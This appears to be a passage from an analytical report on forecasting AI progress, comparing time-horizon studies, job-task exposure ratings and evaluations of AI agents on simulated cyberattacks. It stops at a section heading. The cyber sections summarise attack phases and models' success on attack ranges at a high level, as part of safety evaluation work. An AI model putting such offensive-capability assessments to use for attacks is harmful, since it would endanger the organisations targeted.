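With a steep slope, a forecaster can get far by ranking tasks by length, because a ten-hour task will nearly always become doable after a ten-minute one. When the slope is shallow, the field of work matters more. These are some of the results for the 22 groups of occupations that Mertens and colleagues studied:

| Field | Success rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | not clearly different from zero |
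| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | 0.28 |
| Education and libraries | 61.0% | 0.15 |
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 0.39 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | not clearly different from zero |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 19 percentage points. To express it as a difference in length, convert both success rates to log-odds and divide the difference by the pooled slope:

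(ln(0.690 / 0.310) − ln(0.498 / 0.502)) / 0.27 = 3.0

Each unit is a tenfold change in task length, so moving from repair to legal work lowers success as much as making a task about a thousand times longer. With METR's slope of 2.0, the same gap would be equivalent to making a task only 2.5 times longer.

This calculation assumes that tasks in the two fields take about the same time. On average, the legal tasks took 10.1 hours and the repair tasks 5.1, and allowing for that reduces the factor to about 500. Length can't explain why legal work came last, because construction tasks averaged 12.1 hours and models still succeeded on 68.4% of them.

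There are other reasons to be careful with the ranking. The survey left out purely physical work, so the 69% for repairs covers only written tasks, not the repairs themselves. Each field also had its own raters, and lawyers may have rated more strictly than mechanics. The legal result rests on 600 ratings, about a tenth as many as for computing.

Length still affects when tasks become doable. At the rate of progress in the survey, legal work would take about two years to reach today's success rate for repair work. With a doubling time of 2.7 months, a 25-hour task would reach the success rate of a half-hour task 15 months later. About four fifths of the survey's tasks fall between those lengths, so field and length both matter in this sample, though the widest gap between fields is somewhat larger than the gap between those two lengths. METR's tasks range from seconds to a full day, so their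 differences in length amount to several years of progress.

### Newer models and larger models

Newer models did better on tasks of every length, while larger models had their biggest advantage on short tasks. The regression coefficients in Mertens and colleagues' study give these success rates:

| Models | 10-minute task | 17-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 billion parameters | 63% | 52% |
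| More than 100 billion parameters | 73% | 58% |
| Released in 2023 or 2024 | 63% | 49% |
| Released in 2025 | 71% | 59% |

Larger models outscored smaller ones by about 10 points on the short task and 6 on the long one. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks need extra training in how to combine subtasks, which size alone doesn't provide. If developers made progress only by building bigger models, performance would improve faster on short tasks than on long ones. Progress since 2023 has evidently included something that helps with both.

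Newer models also improved by similar amounts in most fields. This fits a rise in one general ability, at least for written work, and makes the current ranking of fields a reasonable guide to the next few years. But we would also expect it if developers had worked on every field at once.

Mertens and colleagues extend the trend to 2030 and project that AI will by then produce acceptable answers to most of their tasks 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the length of the task. For work as good as an average person's, the range is 85% to 96%, and for better work it is 78% to 91%. They regard these figures as an upper bound, since spending on computing power may not keep growing as fast as it has.

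The projection extrapolates a long way from a short period, using the trend among the best models from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. The survey included no models released in 2026. The high success rates also depend on the shape of the curve near its top, where there were few data. Mertens and colleagues tried a different curve and got similar results, which is mildly reassuring. At a success rate of 88%, a manager would still send back about one answer in eight.

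### Whether the two studies conflict

METR's focus on software explains little of the difference between its slope and the one Mertens and colleagues found. In their MIT survey, the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was 0.29, almost the same as for the whole sample. METR's very short tasks don't explain much either. When Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest ones from METR's data, the slope fell only from 1.08 to 0.99.

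The selection of tasks probably matters more. GPT-4 removed tasks that AI seemed unlikely to help with, and GPT-5 then rejected examples that a model couldn't complete with written output alone. GPT-4 was prompted to consider technology expected within the next 12 to 24 months, according to the blog post *Rising Tides*, which quotes an earlier version of the study. That would have let in some tasks that current models couldn't do. Overall, though, the screening should have raised the success rate. It would also have flattened the slope if it removed mostly long tasks that AI does badly.

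Errors in the estimated durations are another possible problem, because they make a slope look shallower than it is. If people overestimate how long some short tasks take and underestimate some long ones, short and long tasks get mixed together and the measured difference between them shrinks. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and found that a true slope of 1.08 would look like 0.27 only if the typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5. METR's analysis of its own task lengths implies that its researchers' estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about two. Errors of that size in the MIT survey would reduce a slope of 1.08 to roughly 0.7, so they could explain part of the gap between 1.08 and 0.27, but not most of it.

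The durations may also describe a different job from the one the models did. In one example from the survey, which the rater said would take a week, the model has to design a nine-month training programme for future managers at a manufacturing company with 1,200 employees, and describe it in 700 words or fewer. The prompt includes the budget, the staffing limits and the union situation. A person who spent a week on this would presumably use much of it to find out those facts and talk to managers. If the prompt already contains the results of that work, the remaining task is much shorter than the rater's estimate. This seems the most likely reason for the shallow slope, although the survey can't confirm it.

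METR's tasks also leave out workplace context. When METR gave contractors some of the software problems its own staff had solved, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI agents performed as the contractors' times would predict. A METR task rated at two hours might therefore take an insider 7 to 24 minutes. But METR's agents do have to carry out the whole task in a working environment, where they must run every command and deal with every bug.

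How a task is marked can also affect whether it seems to become doable suddenly or gradually. One mistake can make a program fail its tests, so the risk of failure grows with each step, while a report can still be good if one paragraph is weak. Raters may also miss errors in long plans that nobody carries out. However, people are not always more lenient than tests. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their software as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, presumably because code can pass its tests and still not be fit to use.

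In real use, too, success rates fall only gradually as tasks get longer. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's transcripts from November 2025, API requests succeeded about 60% of the time when the task would take a person less than an hour, and about 45% of the time when it would take more than five hours. Anthropic estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate falls to 50% at a task length of about 3.5 hours through the API and about 19 hours in its chat product, compared with two hours on METR's tasks. But Claude judged both whether the tasks succeeded and how long they would take a person. Users also choose what to ask, and they are unlikely to hand over many long tasks that they expect to fail.

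METR's evidence for a steep slope also has weaknesses. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon depended heavily on 14 tasks. The model succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours and on none that take two to four. A different set of 14 tasks could have produced a much gentler curve.

Failures on easy tasks also distort METR's curve. When METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these changes could only raise its success rate. The horizon fell because the curve could now drop more steeply. When METR compared ways of fitting the data, a single slope shared by all models predicted unseen results best, so the differences in slope between METR's models are mostly noise. Noise can't explain the gap between METR's slope and the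 MIT survey's, which is much too large.

The two studies measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. METR's curve is the better guide to work that has to function when someone runs it, while the MIT curve is better for documents that a colleague will read and accept. Neither covers projects that depend on months of shared context, where the slope could be steeper than in either study.

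### Time horizons in nine domains

METR also compared fields by the length of task that models can complete. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), Thomas Kwa and a colleague applied METR's time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. On software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had 50% horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. At one doubling every four months, that gap equals about two years of progress.

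The growth rates differed too. On problems in the style of AIME, an American mathematics contest, horizons doubled roughly every three months. Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months to double the time it could drive without a person taking over. At those rates, mathematics would gain almost seven doublings while driving gained one. When growth rates differ this much, a field that starts behind may overtake one that improves more slowly, so today's ranking may not hold.

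The individual figures are rough. Kwa estimated the human times for one mathematics benchmark by solving a sample of its problems himself. METR had only overall scores for the computer-use benchmarks, so it had to assume their slope matched the one for software. The driving data came from Tesla owners, and METR thinks Tesla's rival Waymo is probably far ahead.

In some domains, a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 minutes to an hour, presumably because finding one relevant moment is not much harder in a longer video. METR considers a time horizon meaningless if doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for most models. In the MIT survey of job tasks, the factor is about 1.08, so by METR's standard a time horizon is not a meaningful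 summary of AI's progress on those tasks.

There are few newer comparisons across domains. In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, far below its horizon for software. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, found that few benchmarks report how long their tasks take people, which makes such comparisons difficult. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), from November, still cites METR's range of 40 to 100 for computer use.

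That range may no longer be accurate. In METR's 2025 data, inaccurate mouse clicks contributed to most of the examined failures on the OSWorld benchmark. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests longer tasks, finds that agents can now operate the screen but lose track of information, act on screens that have since changed and submit work without checking it. Better clicking should have narrowed the gap on short tasks, but the remaining weaknesses are worse on longer tasks, so the ratio for long tasks could have moved either way.

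## Forecasting from ratings of job tasks

Researchers have tested AI on only a small part of the work people do. To forecast the rest, economists ask raters to read descriptions of job tasks and judge whether AI could help with each one. These ratings measure exposure, or how much AI could speed up or perform a task, whether or not anyone uses it that way. If the ratings are good, people should hand over the most exposed tasks to AI first.

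The descriptions usually come from O\*NET, the catalogue of occupations that the MIT survey also drew on. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, used a version with 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. They gave each task one of three ratings:

- **E0:** a language model would not halve the time the task takes without lowering its quality.
- **E1:** a language model alone, used through a chat window, could at least halve the time.
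- **E2:** the model alone could not, but software built on top of it could.

Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill and a model that could process about 2,000 words at once and had no information from the past year. A task that needed longer documents, recent facts or images could be rated E2 at best.

### Scoring a tax preparer

People who fill in tax returns for others make a good example, because Eloundou and colleagues' human raters judged every one of their tasks to be exposed. The table takes seven tasks from O\*NET OnLine's *Tax Preparers* and shows one plausible way to apply the rubric to them:

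| Task | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the fee for preparing the return | E1 | The price rules and the details fit in one prompt |
| Interview clients about income and expenses | E2 | A program could ask most of the questions |
| Review financial records to see which forms are needed | E2 | The records are long and often scanned |
| Look up the law for unusual returns | E2 | The model needs a search tool |
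| Apply deductions and credits | E2 | The model needs this year's rules |
| Compute the tax and fill in the forms | E2 | The model needs a link to tax software |
| Prepare the whole return | E2 | This combines the tasks above |

Eloundou and colleagues add up the ratings in three ways. The narrowest score, α, is the share of tasks rated E1, here 1/7 or 14%. The broadest, ζ, is the share rated E1 or E2, here 100%. Between them is β, which counts each E2 task as half:

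β = (1 + 0.5 × 6) / 7 = 57%

The half is a rough allowance for the effort of building the software.

Small judgements can change these scores a lot. Under the rubric, raters should choose E0 when a task needs a great deal of human contact. If that applies to interviewing clients, β falls to 50% and ζ to 86%. The last task in the table largely repeats the others, so the list counts some work twice.

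The ratings from Eloundou and colleagues imply an order in which AI will take on tasks, though the paper makes no prediction about timing. E1 tasks come first, E2 tasks follow once someone has built the software, and E0 tasks come later or never. The human ratings put only 3% of US workers in jobs where more than half of the tasks were E1. Counting E2 tasks as well raised that to 49%, so most of the forecast exposure depended on software that raters had to imagine.

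The E1 rating is the most informative about what should come first, but it was also the least reliable. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 in 81% of cases, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because each gave the rating to only about one task in seven. GPT-4 gave an E1 to only about a third of the tasks that people had rated E1.

### Why the lists of exposed jobs differ

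Four measures published over ten years put quite different jobs near the top:

| Measure | What it scored | Jobs near the top |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Whole occupations | Data-entry keyers, tax preparers, umpires |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018 | Work activities | Concierges, mechanical drafters |
| Webb, 2020 | Overlap between the wording of patents and of tasks | Clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers |
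| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 (human ratings, β) | Tasks and work activities | Survey researchers, writers, interpreters |

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated the chance that computers could take over each of 702 occupations and concluded that about 47% of US employment was at risk. Experts labelled 70 occupations, and a program trained on those labels scored the rest. Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock rated how well work activities suited machine learning, which then mostly meant predicting an answer from many labelled examples. Michael Webb matched descriptions of workers' tasks to patents for inventions that do the same things.

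Creative work rose in the rankings because the technology changed. Osborne concluded in a set of slides that creative jobs can't be automated, and gave choreographers a 0.00 probability of automation. Ten years later, Eloundou and colleagues' human raters thought a chatbot could halve the time needed for 69% of the tasks of poets, lyricists and creative writers. This is a weaker claim than saying a chatbot could replace these writers, but few people in 2013 expected AI even to save them time.

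Manual work was rated less exposed in the later study mostly because the two studies covered different technologies. Frey and Osborne included robots and other computer-controlled machinery, and gave industrial truck operators a 94% chance of automation. Eloundou and colleagues considered only language models and software built on them, and found 34 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, with no exposed tasks.

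Some differences between ratings come from the method alone. Frey and Osborne's experts had labelled waiting tables as something computers could not take over, but the program gave it a 94% chance of being automated. The experts had labelled judicial law clerks as automatable, but the program gave them a 41% chance. In Eloundou and colleagues' study, people and GPT-4 rated the same occupations in the same year with nearly the same rubric, but their lists of the five most exposed jobs by β had no job in common. GPT-4 ranked mathematicians first and blockchain engineers second.

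The disagreement is smaller across the full list than at the top. The earlier measures and wages together account for 61% to 73% of the variation in the 2023 scores. The scores are therefore of little use for predicting which job comes first, but more useful for broad groups such as clerical or construction work.

### Rating the same tasks at four stages of AI

Researchers can separate changes in technology from changes in method by applying one method to several generations of AI. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) does this for pre-generative machine learning, chatbots, reasoning models and agents.

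They first had a language model split 19,281 O\*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks and estimate how a worker's time divides among them. Three language models then answered the same questions about every subtask at every stage. How much time could AI save (A)? Could AI finish the subtask alone to a professional standard (B)? Would people keep an advantage, for example because the work requires trust or legal authority (C)? The answers, weighted by time and expressed as percentages, give the task's exposure:

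E = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3

Here are the ratings that one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave for preparing a tax return with AI agents:

| Subtask | Share of time | Time saved | AI finishes it alone | People keep an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and review documents | 20% | 50% | Yes | No |
| Compute income, deductions and credits | 25% | 60% | Yes | No |
| Enter data in tax software | 20% | 70% | Yes | No |
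| Review the return | 15% | 65% | Yes | No |
| Communicate with the client | 12% | 30% | No | Yes |
| Authorise the return | 8% | 35% | No | Yes |

The average time saved is 55.1%. AI could finish subtasks that take up 80% of the time, and people keep an advantage in the other 20%, so the score is (55.1 + 80 + 80) / 3 = 71.7. The task's score, averaged over the three rating models, rises from 16.5 before generative AI to 24.3 with chatbots, 51.4 with reasoning models and 69.2 with agents.

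One jump in the ratings may simply repeat the descriptions given to the rating models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated reasoning models as able to finish none of the six subtasks alone, but agents as able to finish four. The rating models had only a written description of each stage, with no test results, and the description of agents includes carrying out multi-step work autonomously. Dominski and colleagues also collected the ratings in 2026, when all four kinds of AI existed, so the rising scores are a reconstruction rather than a successful forecast.

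Occupations ranked almost the same whether the total increase in exposure was measured up to reasoning models or up to agents. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98, partly because the longer period contains the shorter one. Computer programmers had the largest increase up to agents, at 65 points, while dishwashers gained 9.

### Whether splitting tasks changes the answer

Dominski and colleagues also had the same models rate each task as a whole. These are the average scores for AI agents:

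| Rating model | Rated by subtask | Rated as a whole | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 | 32.6 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 40.9 | 38.9 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.7 | 33.7 | 0.87 |

Splitting the tasks raised their scores by 2 to 15 points, depending on the model, but changed their order much less. The average increase of 8.5 points is about as large as the gain Dominski and colleagues attribute to the step from reasoning models to agents. Splitting the tasks could therefore greatly change the forecast date at which exposure passes a fixed level, such as 50.

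It isn't clear whether it is better to rate whole tasks or subtasks. Raters who see only subtasks may forget the work of joining them, while raters who see a whole task may focus too much on its hardest part. Whole-task ratings were slightly more repeatable and agreed more closely across the three models. Subtask ratings were a little better at predicting which workers use AI, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.70 for the three-model average, but for GPT-5.6-luna the whole-task ratings did better, at 0.75 against 0.72. Splitting tasks makes it easier to see how a rater reached a score, but there is little evidence that it gives a better ranking.

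### Ratings compared with recorded use

Eloundou and colleagues' ratings have since passed a fairly demanding test. Between August 2025 and May 2026, a survey asked American workers whether they used generative AI in their jobs. Dominski and colleagues compared the answers for 141 occupations with several exposure measures:

| Exposure measure | Correlation with reported use |
|---|---|
| Four-stage score, before generative AI | −0.01 |
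| Four-stage score, chatbots | 0.40 |
| Four-stage score, agents | 0.57 |
| Increase from before generative AI to agents | 0.71 |
| Increase from chatbots to reasoning models | 0.77 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ | 0.73 |

The 2023 ratings came at least two years before the survey, and they still explain about 54% of the variation in use between occupations. The best of the newer scores does only slightly better, and Dominski and colleagues had several versions to choose from. A correlation of 0.73 is less impressive, though, if it mostly reflects the difference between desk work and manual work. The relationship is weaker within desk work. Exposure rose by 65 points for computer programmers and 56 for web developers, yet 81% of the programmers said they used AI, compared with only 43% of the web developers. Some occupations had as few as 20 respondents, so part of that gap could be due to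 chance.

AI companies can also study their users' conversations. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by O\*NET task. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) cites its finding that in early 2025 at least some workers in 36% of occupations used AI for a quarter or more of their tasks. *Working with AI* (2025), by Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, scored occupations using conversations with the company's Copilot assistant, and the scores broadly matched Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. Conversations are weaker evidence of use at work than a survey of workers, because a question about tax deductions may come from a tax preparer or from someone filling in their own return.

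Low use of AI for a task doesn't show that AI can't do it. Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 workers which of their tasks they would like AI to take over. The ten occupations whose workers wanted this most accounted for only 1.26% of conversations with Claude, so early users evidently weren't representative of the people who wanted help.

### Ratings compared with performance

Two benchmarks test how well AI does professional work. In OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's on assignments from 44 occupations. At its launch in September 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as the expert's or better in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched a month later, tests agents on whole freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. The best agent at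 launch completed 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept.

Both benchmarks consist of work done at a computer, much of which would count as exposed. When they launched, models matched an expert half the time on defined assignments but almost never finished a whole project. A high exposure rating was therefore compatible with either level of performance, though models have improved since then.

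GDPval scores are also more useful for comparing models than for predicting the order in which jobs will be automated. They correlate strongly with academic scores in Zhu's data, so either kind of score could help a company choose a good model for office work, but not predict whether accounting will be automated before law. That requires success rates by occupation. The MIT survey reports success rates by field, and they are higher for written repair tasks than for computing and law, the opposite of what exposure ratings would suggest.

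### Why exposure is not substitution

A tax preparer with 100% exposure might still have half their hours of work left, because a task counts as exposed if AI can halve the time it takes. Eloundou and colleagues also ignore how much each task matters to the job. Office tasks such as booking appointments therefore count as much as cutting hair, which is how barbers came out as reasonably exposed.

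Cost is one reason companies will use AI for less than it could do. Dominski and colleagues had their raters score each subtask twice, once for the technology alone and once allowing for expense, regulation and the state of a typical employer's computer systems. For agents, these constraints lowered the average score from 55.4 to 43.6. The lower score is still only a language model's estimate of what employers would find worthwhile.

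The consequences of mistakes matter too. AI might draft a tax return in minutes, but someone has to check it because a wrong deduction can lead to a penalty. Similarly, Eloundou and colleagues say that lawyers gain much less from AI if they must reread the original documents to verify its answers.

Some work isn't part of any listed task. For example, a good tax preparer notices when a client's answers don't match the receipts, which is part of neither the interview nor the review of records. Eloundou and colleagues concede that their analysis would be largely invalid if jobs don't really divide into tasks. That is probably too pessimistic, given how well the ratings predicted AI use, but predicting use is easier than predicting whether AI can do the job without a person.

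How exposure is spread across a job's tasks also affects what happens to its workers. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, matched patents with the tasks of American occupations since 1850. Employment grew more slowly in occupations where new technology applied to more of the work on average. But among occupations with the same average exposure, those with exposure concentrated in a few tasks did better, because workers could shift their effort to their other tasks. For example, automatic switching replaced telephone operators because it covered nearly everything they did, whereas a tool that files an economist's expense reports gives the economist more time for research.

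This can reverse the ranking that an exposure score suggests. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, compares management consultants, who are highly exposed, with truck drivers, who are not. A consultant has seven or eight different tasks, so a company whose AI does two of them still has to pay a consultant. Long-haul trucking is mostly driving, so a company that automates driving saves the driver's entire wage and has a strong reason to invest. Employment can also rise, even as each worker produces more, if AI makes a service cheaper and people buy much more of it.

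Employment figures so far show only a loose connection between exposure and job losses. Dominski and colleagues found no clear change in total employment between early 2023 and early 2026 in occupations whose exposure had risen more. But the number of workers under 30 in those occupations fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of increased exposure. Office and customer-service jobs accounted for most of that decline, while the technical jobs with the largest gains in exposure contributed little. They don't claim that AI caused the decline, and remote work might explain up to half of it. If AI did cause it, the rise in exposure was a poor predictor of where young workers would be affected.

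### Whether the ratings predicted an order

Exposure ratings have roughly predicted the order in which AI affects occupations. Eloundou and colleagues correctly expected language models to affect writers and programmers well before roofers. Frey and Osborne's ratings, made before language models could write, were much less accurate for creative work. This is probably mainly because language models existed by 2023, so Eloundou and colleagues' raters only had to judge where they would be useful.

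Eloundou and her co-authors also had good information about what was coming next. She and two of the other three worked at OpenAI, and they say that tools OpenAI's partners were already developing influenced the rubric. The rubric's examples of E2 software include programs that search a company's documents or retrieve recent facts from the internet. Such tools are now common, so E2 tasks did follow E1 tasks, but the forecast was about products already in development.

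The ratings are much less useful for forecasting capabilities that are further off. About half of all tasks were rated E0, and the rubric doesn't rank them, so it can't be used to predict whether AI will be able to repair an engine before it can calm an angry customer. The low exposure ratings for jobs that rely on science also fit the models of 2023 better than later ones. The newer four-stage scores don't solve this problem, because the raters already knew what each kind of AI could do. Researchers could test the method properly by rating tasks against a description of AI that nobody has built yet, publishing the predicted order, and later comparing it with what happened.

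## Cyberattacks: estimates by phase and tests from start to finish

Few people have tested AI on whole jobs, so ratings of job tasks are hard to check. Cybersecurity researchers have used both approaches on similar problems. Some split an attack into phases and estimate each phase's cost or chance of success. Others put an AI agent on a simulated company network and see how far it gets through an attack.

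### The costly phases of an attack

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) examined which attacks AI would let people carry out with few resources, using a standard description of an attack in seven phases. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares the tools (weaponization), gets them to the target (delivery), uses a flaw to break in (exploitation) and secures a lasting foothold (installation). The attacker then directs the compromised machines from outside (command and control) and carries out the attack's goal, such as stealing data (actions on objectives).

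Their argument is economic. Some phases of an attack take experts months, so only groups with a lot of money can carry out complex attacks. If AI makes those phases cheap, many more people can afford the whole attack. AI that speeds up an already cheap phase changes much less, however well it scores on tests of that phase.

To find the costly phases, ten of Google's offensive-security experts studied 13 major attacks from 2010 or later. They estimated how many days a typical security expert at the company would need to repeat each phase without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year, and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

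| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

If AI made weaponization free and changed nothing else, the average attack would cost 36% less. Making reconnaissance free as well would bring the total reduction to 55%. AI would have to help with nearly every phase to make attacks ten times cheaper, so a breakthrough in one skill would not cause the collapse in costs that Rodriguez and colleagues worry about.

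These figures are rough because six of the 13 attacks had only one initial estimate, and a single case can dominate an average. The actions on objectives phase cost $525,000 on average where it was a bottleneck, but only $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds attack. The survey also assumed a skilled attacker. A phase that costs an expert little may be impossible for a novice, and AI that supplies the missing skill could help the novice a great deal.

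### What Google DeepMind expected and measured

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text by solving a security problem. It solved 11: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones.

The success rate was 40% for operational security (which includes avoiding detection), 30% for developing malware, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and did not enable breakthroughs. They saw significant potential in reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access to a system), which other tests had neglected.

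The ranking of skills is less reliable than the percentages make it look. If each challenge belongs to one skill, the only whole numbers that fit the percentages are 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, so two of the four rates are each based on a single success.

The ranking was also a poor guide to future progress. A year later, Mythos Preview made its clearest advance in exploitation, the weakest skill in 2025. The reasons for Gemini's failures were more informative. It made simple errors in commands, fell back on generic strategies and kept trying small variations of an idea that hadn't worked. These faults would hurt a model's performance on any long technical task, so someone who expected general improvement had reason to expect progress in every phase of an attack.

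### Whole attacks on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where exploiting one flaw makes it possible to reach the next. An agent gets an objective and has to find and carry out the whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from this range. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average. The table covers some later models, each with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The last column gives a product-rule estimate of how often each model would finish if every step were equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt.

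| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Attempts finished | Expected to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 46% |
| Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |

These models finished 5 of 45 attempts. They would have finished 12 or 13 if every step were equally hard, so some steps are evidently much harder than others. According to Anterola and colleagues, the Institute's study found that the bottlenecks were lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others) and exfiltration (getting stolen data out). An average of 16 steps is therefore a poor measure of how close a model is to finishing, because the hardest steps may still be ahead.

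In May 2026 the Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues list this result next to the average of 22 steps, but the two figures are very unlikely to come from the same attempts. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps total 220, and the six finished attempts would account for 192 of them. That would leave seven steps for each failed attempt, less than half of what Opus 4.6 managed. The average probably comes from the early version.

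Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If both versions of Mythos Preview finished about 45% of attempts on average, a gap as large as the observed one, 3 successes against 6, would still arise about a quarter of the time. Anterola and colleagues put the older models' success rates below 5%, but a model with a 26% success rate would still fail all ten attempts about one time in 20.

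The result also depends on how many tokens the agent may use. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes within 100 million tokens might finish with more. The date when AI first completes this attack in testing therefore depends partly on the limit the testers set.

Anterola and colleagues nonetheless propose a capability threshold based on this range. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once the lower end of the statistical interval for a model's completion rate is above zero. But one success is enough to meet that condition. A model that finishes 5% of its attempts would have a 40% chance of meeting it in ten attempts and a 64% chance in 20, so two equally capable models could easily end up on opposite sides of the threshold.

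The best average on the range doubled in about five months, from 11 steps for a model released in November to 22 for one released in April. This isn't the same as a doubling in the length of tasks that models can complete, because the steps differ in difficulty and the range has only 32. The range will also soon be too easy to distinguish the best models from each other.

### An industrial range and other whole-attack tests

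The Institute's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Epoch AI reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and that no other model had completed it. Those other models include GPT-5.5, which could sometimes complete the corporate attack.

This may mean that competence is uneven even within cybersecurity, or only that the industrial range is harder. If one model did better than another on one range and worse on the other, that would be stronger evidence of unevenness, but with ten attempts each, only a large reversal would be convincing.

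CyScenarioBench, another test of whole attacks, ranks the models in the order their general strength would suggest. In June, Anthropic reported success rates of 16.6% for Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark had scored zero. By the release of Opus 5 in July, Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 had risen to 24.4% and 47.0%, presumably because the test conditions had changed, since the models were the same. The change did not affect the order of the models, but it would have invalidated a forecast of when models would pass 40%.

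### What the ranges leave out

The designers of a range arrange its flaws in a chain, so a complete route through it always exists, whereas a real company may have flaws that don't get an attacker any further. The Institute's corporate range also gives every model the same way in, which makes the scores comparable but removes one of the harder parts of a real attack.

A simulated company also has no staff who might notice an intruder and cut off access. An easily detected agent can carry on in a range, but defenders of a real network could stop it. Criminals also have to choose victims, avoid the police and get paid.

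Some of the differences favour the attacker, though. A criminal group can try hundreds of companies and needs only a few to be badly defended, whereas an agent on a range has to succeed against the one network it is given.

### Where 0.084 and 0.60 come from

Anterola and colleagues compare two ways of estimating the chance of completing a cyberattack. Multiplying estimates for seven phases gives 0.084, while Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts give 0.60. They describe both figures as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold difference as an open question.

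The phase estimates come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which Anterola and colleagues cite under the name of a co-author, Steve Barrett. The paper describes a criminal gang of about ten people that attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

| Phase | Most likely chance of success | Plausible range |
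|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution (running the attackers' programs) | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 70% | 25–90% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection of data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact (encrypting files) | 80% | 60–90% |
| **All seven** | **8.4%** | |

Most importantly, the gang has no useful AI. Murray and colleagues meant these figures as a baseline for estimating how much AI would add. So 0.084 is the figure for people attacking real companies, while 0.60 is for an AI agent attacking a simulation.

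The gap also depends on the model. GPT-5.5's result is 2.4 times the phase estimate, while Opus 4.6 finished no attempts, so its result is below the estimate. A fault in the method of multiplying phases would not appear with one model and disappear with another.

The baseline figures are uncertain. Criminals rarely publish their failures, so Murray and colleagues combined reports from security companies with their own judgement, and a security expert reviewed the result. The 50% for execution, for example, is based on a guess about how often a small company's antivirus software or staff would stop the attackers' programs.

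### How much of the gap is arithmetic

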